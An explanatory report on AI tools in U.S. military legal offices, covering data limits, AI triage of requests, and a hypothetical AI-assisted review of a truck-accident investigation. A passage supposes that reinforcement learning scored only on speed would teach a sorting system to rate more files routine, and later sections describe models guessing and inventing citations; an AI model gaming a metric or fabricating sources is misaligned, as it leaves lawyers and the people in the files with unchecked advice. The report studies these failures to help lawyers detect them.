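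No AI legal research product appears to have public approval for CUI in a military legal office as of early December 2026. The nearest candidate is Lexis+ for Government, which in July became the first legal research product certified under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services. According to LexisNexis' *Lexis+® for Government Becomes the First Legal Research Solution to Achieve FedRAMP®* (2026), the certification covers research, citation checking and document analysis, and the company plans to add its AI functions later. The Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, sponsored the certification. Thomson Reuters' *Built for the way courts decide* lists Westlaw Government as only "In Process" for FedRAMP.

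Even full FedRAMP status might not be enough. Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026) explains that a FedRAMP Moderate authorization carries over to the Pentagon only at Impact Level 2, and that a service that holds CUI needs a separate authorization at level 4 or 5. Knox sells help with such authorizations, so it has reason to stress the difficulty, but its account fits DISA's definitions. For now, a military lawyer can look up the law in a research database, leaving client facts out of the query, and copy the text of the rule into GenAI.mil. This is clumsy, but the lawyer has at least seen the source, which might not happen if the lawyer asked the chatbot for the rule.

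Lawyers who advise on operations often work on classified networks, where GenAI.mil was planned but not yet available in January. Other AI systems are available on these networks. Ask Sage (2025) advertises a version at Impact Level 6, and the U.S. Marine Corps announcement *United States Marines Corps Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence Workshop* refers to authorized language models on both the unclassified network and the Secret network, SIPR. Commercial models also run in the Maven Smart System, the military's main software for combining battlefield data. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 removing Claude from classified systems, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters in September that the work was about 90% done. Maven's users had moved to ChatGPT and Grok by then.

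None of these sources describes a classified tool built or approved for legal work. After the quick change of supplier, an operational lawyer who had learned over a year where one model tended to err on the law of war would have had to start again with another.

### A cross-examination

Suppose Sergeant Ortiz now faces a court-martial for stealing the goggles. Her defense counsel, Captain Lee, wants help preparing to cross-examine the supply clerk. The clerk told investigators that only Ortiz had the key, but said in an earlier statement that it hung on a hook by the door. Lee also has the investigators' report, the clerk's disciplinary record and a clinic's note about the clerk's memory. Ortiz has told Lee in private that she once lent the key to a friend.

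Lee opens ChatGPT Mil, which is approved for CUI, on a government laptop. If the Army follows the list on the Marine portal, Lee can enter the two statements, the report and the disciplinary record. Lee can't enter the clinic's note, although it may be the best material Lee has.

Confidentiality is harder because Lee's opponent is the government. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that data on the platform stays in the government environment and does not train the company's "public or commercial models". That would address concerns about leaks to competitors, but it does not cover who inside the department can read a stored chat, or whether a government-only model might learn from it. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, and Grok's version has "reusable playbooks" meant to spread institutional knowledge. A defense counsel would not want a trial strategy spread that way.

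Lee does have some legal protection. The standard notice on Defense Department computers warns users that they are monitored, but adds that using the system is not consent to investigators searching privileged communications or a lawyer's work product. A government system with that notice is safer for confidential information than the public chatbot in the *Heppner* case, where, the National Law Review reports, the judge found no expectation of confidentiality in a third-party tool. But the notice only limits what investigators may do, and does not prevent a prosecutor from accidentally finding a chat in a badly configured workspace.

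Based on what is public, Lee should not enter what Ortiz said about the key. Lee could upload the clerk's two statements, which the prosecution already has, but the wording of the request can reveal the defense. Anyone who read "Find every contradiction about who could reach the key" could see where the cross-examination is going. A request for a neutral table of everything the clerk said, with page numbers, reveals much less and still saves an evening's work. Lee can then pick out the detail about the hook by the door and write the questions without the model. The table is still information relating to the representation, so Lee needs some basis for thinking the chat is private, but a leak would do far less harm.

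Using these tools is much easier for the prosecutor, whose client is the government. A chat that stays on a government system mostly stays with the client, so the prosecutor can enter the whole file except the health records. If the tools work well, this gives the prosecution a real advantage. Defense counsel have the strongest reasons to refuse to use them, but DeLaCerda warns that as models improve, refusing may itself fall short of a lawyer's duty of competence.

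This problem seems fixable. DeLaCerda points to CalibrateAI, an Army pilot for contracting staff, which let offices restrict information to users with a need to know. The Army's Trial Defense Service, which supervises defense counsel separately from the prosecutors' offices, could ask for a workspace that only its own lawyers can open. It would also need written terms barring anyone from training a model on the contents and barring administrators from reading them without telling the defense. With those terms and Ortiz's consent, Lee could mention the lent key in the prompt and ask how the prosecutor might use it.

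## Sorting incoming requests by urgency and difficulty

Captain Lee has one client, but the legal office that advises the commander may have dozens of files waiting, and someone there has to decide which to open first and who should handle each one. Triage means sorting requests this way before anyone analyzes them, and lawyers often do it themselves. Oakley's *How AI Saved JA* describes an Air Force base office in 2024 where everyone works evenings and weekends and attorneys "triaged incoming contracts, fiscal, environmental, and ethics reviews". The piece is fiction, written for a contest about the service's lawyers in 2049, but Oakley heads the general law section at an Air Force headquarters and presumably knows how such offices work.

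Civilian courts already have software for sorting incoming requests. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), which reproduces a Council of Europe register of AI in court systems, lists 43 systems for triage, case allocation and workflow. Advisers to the Council of Europe write that automated tools can allocate cases and check their admissibility "almost instantaneously". Sorting requests correctly is harder than sorting them quickly, partly because a legal office has several different goals for the sorting.

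### What the sort has to produce

An office needs to know each request's type, deadline, difficulty and missing documents, and which lawyer should take it. A tool can be good at identifying one of these and bad at another, so it makes sense to test them separately.

The type of request determines who may answer it. Under the division of work the Department of War recommended in March, a fuel spill at a home base goes to the general counsel's environmental lawyers. A spill during a deployment is probably "operational environmental law", which belongs to judge advocates. Requests about either spill will mention fuel, soil and cleanup costs, so a tool that sorts by subject will send them to the same lawyers unless it also checks where the unit is.

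Software finds dates well, but a file may contain a dozen, and the deadline that matters may not be the one on the cover sheet. A commander might mark a request "urgent" because of a planned trip, while an unmarked file has a legal deadline on Thursday.

Checking for missing documents is the safest job to automate, and a plain checklist is often enough. AskTOP's *Military Police Battalion Legal Section Procedure For Submitting Article 15 Packets SOP* lists what one Army unit had to submit for an Article 15, the procedure by which a commander punishes minor misconduct without a court-martial. The commander must complete a form that states the action requested and attach evidence of the alleged offense. Software can confirm that a witness statement is attached, but a lawyer should judge whether it supports the alleged offense.

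Difficulty is the hardest output to predict, because a single sentence can make a file difficult. The report on the missing goggles looks routine until someone notices the supply clerk's earlier remark that the key hung on a hook by the door. Difficulty is also separate from urgency. A power of attorney for a soldier who flies tonight is urgent but easy, while a review of a new weapon may be very difficult and not due for months. If a tool combines the two in one "priority" score, a supervisor can't tell how urgent or how difficult a request is, and needs to know both to choose a lawyer.

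Choosing which attorney should handle a request depends on facts that may not be in any database. Software can count each captain's open files, but it may have no record that one captain leaves on Friday, or that another helped the investigating officer plan the interviews and so should not review the findings.

### From intake to assignment

In an office with a sorting tool, a sensible sequence would be:

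1. The request arrives, and the software logs it. Nobody has decided anything yet, but the tool has now read the file, so the need-to-know limits that DeLaCerda describes already apply.
2. The software proposes a type and lists missing documents. A paralegal decides whether to accept the file or return it.
3. The software lists the dates it found. The paralegal sets the deadline and asks a lawyer if the law might impose an earlier one.
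4. The software proposes a level of difficulty. A supervising lawyer looks at the file and decides.
5. The supervisor assigns the file to a lawyer.
6. The assigned lawyer reads it and can send it back up if it is harder than it looked.

A busy office will be most tempted to automate the fourth step completely. A unit will complain within the hour if the software wrongly returns its file as incomplete, but probably no one will notice if the software rates a difficult file as easy.

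### When sorting is a legal judgment

Putting files in order of arrival is clerical work, but rating them as priority or routine can in effect decide part of a legal question if the rating determines how much of each file a lawyer reads. Suppose a senior lawyer reads every exhibit in a priority file, while a captain reads only the summary of a routine one. If the tool rates the goggles file as routine, nobody will weigh the clerk's remark about the hook on page 31 before the office finds the investigation legally sufficient.

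People can create the same problem without software. Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases* describes new Army rules that put a misconduct complaint through a "credibility assessment" before a full investigation begins. This may save a good deal of wasted work, but someone has to decide when the least is known, and a complaint that fails may never get a closer look.

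Congress has reserved the sorting of the most serious crimes for special trial counsel, the independent prosecutors who handle murder, sexual assault and similar "covered" offenses. Article 24a of the military code, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, gives them "exclusive authority to determine if a reported offense is a covered offense". The U.S. Marine Corps' *Flow of Allegation from Report to Referral* quotes the matching court-martial rule, which requires others to forward all reports of covered offenses promptly. The U.S. Navy JAG Corps' *How to Report a Covered Offense* explains that the commander may not take disciplinary action on a covered offense until special trial counsel return or defer the case. If a tool classifies a domestic violence report as minor discipline, a commander could unlawfully punish the accused before any special trial counsel has seen the report.

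The facts do not always determine this label, so better software would not make it automatic. In one Marine case, special trial counsel treated a man's alleged attack on his wife as domestic violence, which is a covered offense. They then decided the evidence fell short of their standard and deferred the case to his command. A general sent it to a court-martial as assault and aggravated assault, which are not covered offenses. The trial judge dismissed those charges, but the Navy and Marine Corps appeals court reinstated them in January. In *United States v. Kruse*, Gross (2026) wrote for the court that in "many circumstances" the same report could support either kind of charge.

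The U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals reached a different result in a sexual harassment case. It found that, in the circumstances, a commander could not send the underlying conduct to a court-martial after special trial counsel had declined to do so. The same label may therefore have different consequences in two services, so a tool trained on one service's files could be wrong about the other's.

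Software can still help by sending special trial counsel every report that might involve a covered offense, as long as only counsel can send reports back. Reviewing an unnecessary referral would take a prosecutor a few minutes.

### What the Air Force District of Washington asked for

The most detailed public plan for software that sorts requests in a military legal office comes from the Air Force District of Washington, the command that supports Air Force operations around the capital. On 3 June 2026, the Air Force invited small companies to propose AI tools for the district's lawyers through a federal program that funds early research. The notice, in HigherGov's *Leveraging AI/ML for Optimizing JAG Data, Decision Making, and Military Justice Outcomes*, describes the current process as "labor-intensive and prone to delays" because staff review and update records by hand.

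The Air Force wants software that classifies incoming documents, extracts details such as names and dates, and detects anomalies, or items that differ from the usual pattern. It also wants forecasts of cases, help in allocating staff and quick generated answers to questions. Anomaly detection is the feature closest to a difficulty rating, but an unusual document isn't necessarily a difficult one. A page scanned upside down is an anomaly but is easy to deal with. The goggles file is harder, yet it would probably look normal because it has the usual forms in the usual order.

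The "desired outcome" is to cut processing delays by 50 to 70 percent. The Air Force set this target before anyone had built the system, and the notice does not give the current delay, so there is no baseline for measuring the cut. Companies had until 22 July to apply. The first phase tests designs on simulated data for six months, so even if a contract had been signed the day after the deadline, the phase would run until late January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither an award nor a result is public.

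Sorting alone could hardly reduce delays that much. If the same lawyers spend the same time on each file, moving one file forward moves others back, and the average wait stays about the same. The time would have to be saved in other ways, such as spotting incomplete files on the first day, retyping less, drafting faster or reading less. Only reading less directly reduces the scrutiny a file gets, and a single figure for delay would not show which change had produced the improvement. The notice also calls for reinforcement learning to improve workflow. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behavior to earn a higher score, so if the score rewards only speed, the system will learn to treat more files as routine.

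In the second phase, the software must find missing values in legal data and fill them in with estimates, a technique called imputation, with more than 90 percent accuracy. This should be limited to statistics. If 3 percent of old cases lack a closing date, estimated dates will barely change the average. But if a discharge file lacks the date on which the service member received notice, an estimate would hide the defect the lawyer is supposed to find. In an individual file, the software should leave the gap visible and request the document.

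### An illustrative example with 400 requests

In a hypothetical example, a legal office receives 400 requests, of which 20 are difficult. Its tool correctly flags 90 percent of the difficult requests and wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest.

| | Priority pile | Routine pile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not difficult | 57 | 323 | 380 |
| Total | 75 | 325 | 400 |

Only 18 of the 75 priority files, about one in four, are difficult. The other 57 are false alarms, which may annoy lawyers but only waste their time. The serious errors are in the routine pile, where 2 of the 325 files are difficult.

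Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The tool sorted 341 files correctly, or 85 percent, but a tool that called every file routine would score 95 percent while missing every difficult file. An office should therefore ask a vendor what share of difficult files the tool misses and how the vendor measured that share. Measuring it requires lawyers to read a set of files closely, including those the tool called routine.

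In this example, all the time saved comes from reading 325 files less closely, including two that needed a careful review. If a careful review takes three hours and a quicker reading takes one, reviewing all 400 files carefully would take 1,200 hours. Sorting them first reduces this to 550 hours, a saving of 54 percent.

Suppose the office made the tool more cautious, so that it caught 19 difficult files but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the others. The priority pile would grow from 75 files to 133, so lawyers would do 58 additional careful reviews to catch one more difficult file. The extra work may be worthwhile if that file concerns someone's liberty, but probably not if it concerns a retirement gift.

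### Catching what the tool missed

The office could audit a random 10 percent of the routine pile, about 33 files, as a safeguard, but it would have only about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the two difficult files. It would have to check about 95 files to have an even chance. If the 10 percent audit finds neither, the office may wrongly conclude that the tool missed nothing.

Random audits are better for measuring the tool than for protecting the people in the files. If the office receives the same mix of requests every month, a year of 10 percent audits has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one miss, which would show that the tool has a problem. But about nine in ten of the missed files would not be audited.

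For that reason, a lawyer should read every file, and the tool should affect only the order in which files are read, who reads them and how much time is set aside for each. Oakley imagines software that analyzes legal issues and leaves a final "spot-check" to lawyers. If that meant opening one file in ten, most commanders would receive advice on files that no lawyer had read. Even a lawyer who opens every file may read one less carefully after seeing it rated "routine", because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The office could reduce this bias by hiding the rating until the lawyer has finished reading.

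Some categories of request should go to a senior lawyer however the tool rates them. Reasonable candidates are possible covered offenses, the written advice that Article 34 requires before a general court-martial, strikes, new weapons, and complaints against senior officers. This rule works only if the office identifies the type of request correctly, so the office should check both the requester's form and the software's label, and send the request to a senior lawyer if either indicates a listed category.

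The office can also focus its audits on files the tool is likely to have missorted, such as those that scored just below the cutoff, unusual kinds of request, files on which the paralegal disagreed with the tool, and short files with serious consequences. Suppose 65 of the 325 routine files have at least one of these features, including both difficult files. If the office checks 33 of the 65, it has about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one difficult file, for the same work as the random audit. If neither difficult file is among the 65, the office will miss both however often it repeats the targeted audit, so a few of the 33 checks should stay random.

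## Drafting a legal review with an AI assistant

Once a supervisor has assigned a file, a language model can save the lawyer a lot of time in writing the review, and it can also strongly influence the advice. In a hypothetical case, Captain Novak, a judge advocate, receives a file on an Army vehicle accident for a legal sufficiency review.

On the night of 10 November, a cargo truck ran off a range road during a training exercise. Specialist Reyes was driving. Private Dunn, in the passenger seat, injured her back, and Sergeant Moss, who was following in another vehicle, radioed for help. The battalion commander appointed Lieutenant Brandt to investigate and put four questions in the appointment memorandum: how fast was the truck going, had Reyes had enough rest, was the truck in good condition, and did anyone's negligence cause the accident?

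Three weeks later, Brandt submitted an 84-page report. Brandt found that Reyes was driving at about 35 miles per hour where the limit was 25, that Reyes was adequately rested, and that Reyes's negligence caused the accident. Brandt recommended a written reprimand for Reyes and a brake inspection for every truck in the battalion, but made no finding about the condition of Reyes's truck.

### The questions the reviewer must answer

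Army Regulation 15-6 governs these investigations. The U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 15–6* (2016) required a legal review of every completed investigation and gave the reviewer four questions:

1. Did the proceedings comply with legal requirements, including those in the appointment memorandum?
2. Were there errors and, if so, were they substantial or harmless, what effect did they have, and what would correct them?
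3. Does more evidence support each finding than supports a contrary conclusion?
4. Are the recommendations consistent with the findings?

The 2016 edition also recommended, but did not require, that the reviewer advise the commander whether the evidence supported further findings or called for more investigation.

That edition is no longer in force. Bracknell's *The Army’s ‘New’ Investigative Standards Are Not New at All* discusses its replacement, dated 22 June 2025. According to Global Military Justice Reform's *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (2025), the public argument about the new edition was over paragraphs 1-8 to 1-10, whereas the reviewer's questions were in paragraph 2-7. Novak can't infer from this that the questions stayed the same. She can use the 2016 list to see what to look for, but has to take the operative wording from the edition in force.

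One of the 2025 changes, a credibility assessment before any fact-finding, may also bear on the first question. *Army updates misconduct investigations, will punish false accusations* (South, 2025) treated it as a rule about misconduct complaints, but Bracknell, quoted by Global Military Justice Reform, writes that the Army applied the new guidance to all administrative investigations, including mishaps. A report of a vehicle accident would easily pass the assessment, but Novak should still check whether the current edition requires someone to record it. A model that learned the rules from the 2016 edition, which was in force for nine years and is still easy to find online, might not check for that record.

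### Building the chronology

Novak starts a new chat. Under the 2016 edition, the lawyer who advised the investigating officer was not to do the legal review if the office could avoid it. If Brandt's adviser had polished the findings in a shared chat and Novak continued in it, the model would have the adviser's reasoning in its context while drafting the review meant to check that reasoning.

She asks for a table of every dated event in the file, with the exhibit and page for each. Language models are good at this. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* describes a comparison from early 2025 in which every AI tool scored above a baseline set by lawyers at summarizing documents and analyzing transcripts. Models have improved a great deal since.

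The table shows a conflict that Brandt missed. The guard roster lists Reyes on duty until 0600 on the day of the accident, and the motor pool log shows Reyes signing for the truck at 0815. Moss told Brandt that Reyes "had the morning off to sleep", and Brandt relied on that statement for the finding about rest. The three documents are forty pages apart, so a tired reader could easily fail to connect them.

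Novak has to decide what to conclude from this. Reyes had at most two and a quarter hours to sleep before signing for the truck but may have slept all afternoon, a period the file doesn't cover. The finding might be right, so a draft that called it "contradicted by the evidence" would go too far. Calling it "supported" would mean relying on a sergeant who seems to have been wrong about the morning.

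The same table wrongly puts Moss's call for help at 0243 on 11 November, five hours after the crash at 2140. That time comes from the range control log, which is kept in Coordinated Universal Time, five hours ahead of local time at this base in November. Moss actually called three minutes after the crash. The page that Brandt copied does not give the time zone, but Novak knows it from working with the range. Even if she hadn't, she would have wondered why a sergeant would sit beside an injured soldier for five hours before calling anyone. If she had let the entry stand, the next draft might have recommended action against Moss.

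### Finding the rules

The tool can also list the rules that apply and check the file against them. This kind of research was harder for the systems in the early 2025 comparison. Vals AI reported that on questions that took several steps through company filings, the lawyers scored 70.1 percent and the only AI tool that competed scored 55.2 percent. Current models search far better, but Novak still opens the regulation itself to confirm the edition and the wording.

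Suppose the tool reports that the file contains no rights-warning form for Reyes. Under the U.S. Army's 2016 edition, an investigator had to tell soldiers suspected of an offense about their rights under Article 31 of the military code before questioning them. Whether Brandt broke that rule depends on when Brandt began to suspect Reyes. The file doesn't show this, so Novak has to phone Brandt.

Novak kept two documents out of the tool. In one, Reyes told a safety investigator, "I was probably doing 40." A copy of this statement somehow ended up in Brandt's file. The Army may run a safety investigation, meant to prevent future accidents, alongside an administrative one like Brandt's. The 2016 edition cites another Army regulation that allows only nonprivileged information from the safety investigation to be shared with the administrative one. The statement is the most damaging evidence of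 speed, so a model that read it would probably build its analysis around it. Novak is withholding it until she knows whether it is privileged, which may depend on what the safety investigator promised Reyes.

If the statement is privileged, she has to decide how much harm it did. The military police estimated 35 miles per hour from the skid marks, and Dunn told Brandt "about 30", so the evidence that Reyes was speeding is good enough without the statement, and the error looks harmless for that finding. It may not be harmless for the negligence finding if reading the statement persuaded Brandt that no further investigation was needed.

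The other document is a hospital letter about Dunn's back, which Novak left out because entering protected health information is banned. The letter says Dunn may never be able to work again. The 2016 edition required the next higher authority to appoint the investigation when a training accident was in the gravest class and someone was likely to be permanently and totally disabled. If the current edition keeps that rule, the battalion commander may have been the wrong person to appoint Brandt. Without the letter, a tool will probably describe the appointment as proper. Novak would not think to check this rule unless she had read the letter, but she can find it without entering anything about Dunn, by asking who must appoint an investigation when a training accident is likely to cause permanent total disability.

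### Matching evidence to findings

The reviewer's third question requires a comparison. Novak can't say that more evidence supports a finding than supports a contrary conclusion until she knows what the contrary conclusion would be. If she asked the tool to list the evidence for each finding, she would get a neat table in which every finding had support. She asks for the evidence on both sides instead:

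| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes was driving at about 35 mph; the limit was 25 | Military police estimate from skid marks; Dunn: "about 30" | Reyes: "25, maybe less" |
| Reyes was adequately rested | Moss: Reyes "had the morning off to sleep" | Guard duty until 0600; Reyes signed for the truck at 0815 |
| Reyes's negligence caused the accident | The speed | Maintenance entry of 28 October: truck "pulls left under braking"; police sketch: truck left the road on the left |

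The last row matters most because a mechanic noted two weeks before the accident that the truck pulled to the left under braking, and the truck later ran off the left side of the road. Brandt did not discuss the maintenance entry, although the recommendation to inspect every truck's brakes suggests that Brandt had some suspicion about them.

A model can also assess which side of the table is stronger, and its assessment may be sensible, but it has only the documents to work from. Brandt watched the witnesses talk, and Novak can ask a mechanic whether this fault could put a truck in a ditch at 35 miles per hour. The review is also meant only to test Brandt's findings. A draft that blamed the brakes would repeat Brandt's error in the other direction, since nobody has inspected the truck.

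### Drafting the conclusion

The tool could now write a conclusion that the investigation is legally sufficient, that it is sufficient except for the finding of negligence, or that it should go back to Brandt. It could argue any of these competently, so Novak should give little weight to how well it argues the one it produces.

Novak's choice depends on whether the missing finding about the truck is a substantial error, and that depends on what the commander will do with the report. If he only wanted to know whether to put up more speed signs, the omission would hardly matter. But he is about to reprimand Reyes for causing the accident, and a brake fault would be Reyes's best answer. Novak decides the report should go back.

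When she phones the motor pool about the maintenance entry, she learns that the truck is due for repair on Monday, which none of the documents mention. Once it is repaired, nobody will be able to tell what condition the brakes were in. She calls the commander the same afternoon, before the memorandum is written, and advises him to hold the repair, which is the most useful legal advice he receives in the matter.

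### Writing the memorandum

The tool can now turn Novak's notes into a memorandum. It can set out the facts, put the answers to the four questions in order, add the citations and mark the document as privileged, as the 2016 edition directed.

Stock phrases need the most care because a model can attach them to any investigation, even if nobody has opened the file. In a 2023 review, an Air Force legal office wrote that an investigating officer (IO) had been thorough and had applied the proper standard to each allegation, and that "the preponderance of the evidence supports the IO's findings of fact". The passage appears in AFBCMR's *Docket Number BC-2024-01561*, a record from the Air Force's board for correcting military records. The lawyer who wrote it may well have checked every exhibit, but the wording alone doesn't show that.

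Novak deletes the model's final paragraph and writes her own:

> The evidence does not yet support the finding that Specialist Reyes's negligence caused the accident, because the investigation did not address the condition of the truck. I recommend that you return the report to Lieutenant Brandt for an inspection of the brakes and a finding on them before you decide on a reprimand.

She also changes "should" to "must" where the draft says that the commander "should" let Reyes respond before issuing a reprimand. Under the 2016 edition, the soldier had to receive written notice, the supporting evidence and at least 10 days to reply, unless another regulation provided its own safeguards. The change is necessary if the rule that now governs reprimands says the same.

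### Reading the file or the draft first

Before she uploaded anything, Novak read the appointment memorandum and Brandt's findings, about five pages in all, and saw that the findings did not answer the commander's question about the truck. She wrote in her notes, "Condition of truck? Why inspect brakes?"

There is a good case for Novak writing down her own answer before she reads the tool's draft. A lawyer who starts from a draft finding of "legally sufficient" will tend to read the exhibits for confirmation. The draft also determines which facts the lawyer sees first and which are missing, and an omission is much harder to notice than a false statement. If Novak already has her own answer, she can compare it with the tool's. Because the two were reached separately, agreement is some evidence that both are right, and disagreement shows her where to look. If she reads the draft first, she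 may not be able to tell whether she agrees with it or has merely absorbed it. Even capable writers may defer too much. The American Arbitration Association's podcast page *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* summarizes a Minnesota trial on legal reasoning in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI.

One reason to start from the draft is to save time. In an office with two hundred files waiting, a captain who works up an easy file alone has less time for a hard one. A lawyer's first impression can also mislead. Novak had fixed on the brakes and might have skimmed the evidence about rest, which she had not questioned until she saw the tool's table. Starting from a draft is also normal in a legal office, where a senior lawyer reads a captain's memorandum without first analyzing the whole file.

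That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The senior lawyer can start from the captain's draft because the captain has read the file. If the captain starts from a model's draft, nobody may have read the file.

The argument about time is harder to answer, but a provisional view need not take long, and Novak's took ten minutes. She could reasonably read the appointment memorandum, the findings and the main witness statements, write a sentence on each of the reviewer's four questions, use the tool for the chronology and the table of evidence, and only then ask it for a draft conclusion. She would still save most of the time, because producing the tables and prose by hand takes far longer than writing four sentences. For a simple file, such as one about a scratched bumper where the driver admits everything and nobody was hurt, a one-word answer to each question might be enough.

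### What a randomized trial measured

Early research on legal AI mostly tested models working alone, as Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) noted when they reported a trial of people working with GPT-4. Studies of models from GPT-4's generation generally found that AI made legal work faster but did little to improve its quality.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer kinds of tool in a randomized trial. They assigned upper-level law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval; with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers; or with no AI. The six tasks included drafting a persuasive letter, analyzing a complaint and drafting a nondisclosure agreement. Two law firms and the universities of Minnesota and Michigan paid for the work. Schwarcz and colleagues report that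 OpenAI and vLex, which then owned Vincent, gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the project.

Accounts of the sample size differ. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covers the preprint of March 2025, gives 127 students. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from the company whose name Vincent now carries, gives 137. The published abstract reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. The preprint had a somewhat wider range and separate figures for each tool, all in comparison with students who had no AI:

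| Result in the preprint | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, across four tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, across five tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Gain in productivity | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Fabrications, in total | 3 | 11 |

For a legal office with a backlog, time saved is a more relevant measure than productivity. Finishing a task in 37 percent less time, the largest saving, raises output per hour by about 59 percent, so productivity figures above that must include something besides speed, presumably better quality. Better quality is valuable, but it does not shorten the wait for a review. Even the largest saving would cut a three-hour review only to just under two hours.

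The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. LawNext mentions one exception, in which o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to focus on a single document, the complaint the researchers gave them. Novak's task is similar because nearly everything she needs is in the file, but her file contains many conflicting documents. In general, a memorandum could have scored higher in this trial without being more correct about the brakes.

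Fabrications were uncommon with both tools. If 127 students each completed all six tasks, and the researchers divided the assignments evenly among o1-preview, Vincent and no AI, each group would have about 254 assignments. That would mean one fabrication for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent. The comparison with unaided students is less clear. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* reports fewer fabrications with Vincent than without AI. The published abstract contains the weaker claim that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The weaker claim is safer because two or three errors could reverse the order when the counts are this small, and because vLex was selling Vincent.

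Both tools date from 2024, so these counts are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Newer systems commonly combine retrieval with reasoning, and Schwarcz and colleagues expected that combination to produce larger gains than either alone. The results are also limited because the participants were students, not military lawyers, and no commander was going to act on what they wrote. Their experience, though, was probably closer to that of a captain a year out of training than to that of a staff judge advocate.

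*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced defenders in New Jersey's public defender office put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a user's own documents. Although they had given it a small set of relevant briefs, 66 percent of its answers had problems. These ranged from invented citations to excessive length, so the figure is not a rate of legal error. The paper still calls such failure rates unacceptable in practice, because mistakes in public defense can affect the outcome of a case.

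These results are compatible with the trial because the defenders judged the tool's raw output, while the trial measured the work students handed in after using it. A tool whose answers often need correcting can still help someone who corrects them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article by one of the trial's researchers, similarly argues that what matters is whether lawyers with AI do better than comparable lawyers without it. A vendor's accuracy score for the tool alone would therefore not show a military office how good its signed reviews will be.

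J.J. Prescott, another of the researchers, told Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that he hopes law firms and companies will carry out more such evaluations themselves. A staff judge advocate could run a small one with old files. The best files would be investigations that a lawyer found sufficient but that later turned out to have defects, because the office already knows what the reviewer should have caught. Captains new to the files would review half of them with the tool and half without, in random order. A senior lawyer would then count the defects they found, without knowing which reviews had used the tool. The office would also record how long each review took.

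## How AI-drafted legal reviews go wrong

Fabrications were rare in Schwarcz and colleagues' trial, but a draft without them can still be badly wrong. Captain Novak's draft on the truck accident could contain at least seven kinds of error. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, ordered roughly from errors a reviewer could catch in a minute to errors that might take an afternoon.

| Error | Example in the draft | What a reviewer must do to notice it | Does retrieval reduce it? |
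|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Cites a decision of the Army's records-correction board that does not exist | Look it up | Yes, a lot |
| Misquoted source | Quotes Private Dunn as saying "about 35" when she said "about 30" | Compare the quotation with the exhibit | Yes, mostly |
| Real source that does not support the point | Cites Sergeant Moss's statement as proof that Specialist Reyes slept | Read the statement and ask what it proves | A little |
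| Superseded rule, or another service's rule | Applies the 2016 edition of Army Regulation 15-6 | Check the edition and the service | Only if the collection is current and covers the right service |
| Missing fact | Leaves out the maintenance entry about the brakes | Read the whole file and sometimes phone someone | Only if the fact is in the file |
| Slanted conclusion | Finds the investigation sufficient because the request mentioned a coming reprimand | Read the prompt and work out the answer independently | No |
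| Unwarranted certainty | "The evidence clearly establishes that Specialist Reyes was adequately rested" | Weigh the evidence | Hardly |

### Sources that do not exist or do not fit

A board decision has a year and a docket number in a fixed format, so a model can write a plausible citation to one that never existed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI published, proves that the usual training method leads to some errors even if every training text is correct. Writing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because it requires making that judgment about every statement the model might produce. A model that can't reliably distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will therefore sometimes write invalid ones. Always answering "I don't know" would prevent these errors, but it would make the model useless.

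Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" more often. According to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), this has not solved the problem because most tests count only correct answers, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know."

Models are worse at recalling some kinds of authority than others. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9 percent of the models' references to precedents were invented or misquoted, against 14.8 percent of their references to statutes. The rate was highest in criminal procedure, where the models cited the fewest authorities. The models tested included o3, from 2025, so current models probably make fewer of these errors. But the pattern should concern military lawyers, because board decisions and service regulations are also sparse in training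 text. The error rate fell for every model when the researchers supplied the text of the law, which is the main reason to expect retrieval to help.

A model can misquote a witness by repeating a figure that appears often elsewhere in the file. Lieutenant Brandt's report repeatedly gives the truck's speed as 35 miles per hour, so the model is likely to write "35" wherever the draft mentions speed, even in a quotation from Private Dunn. This small change makes Dunn appear to confirm a finding she partly disagreed with. The model is much more likely to quote her correctly if it is given her statement.

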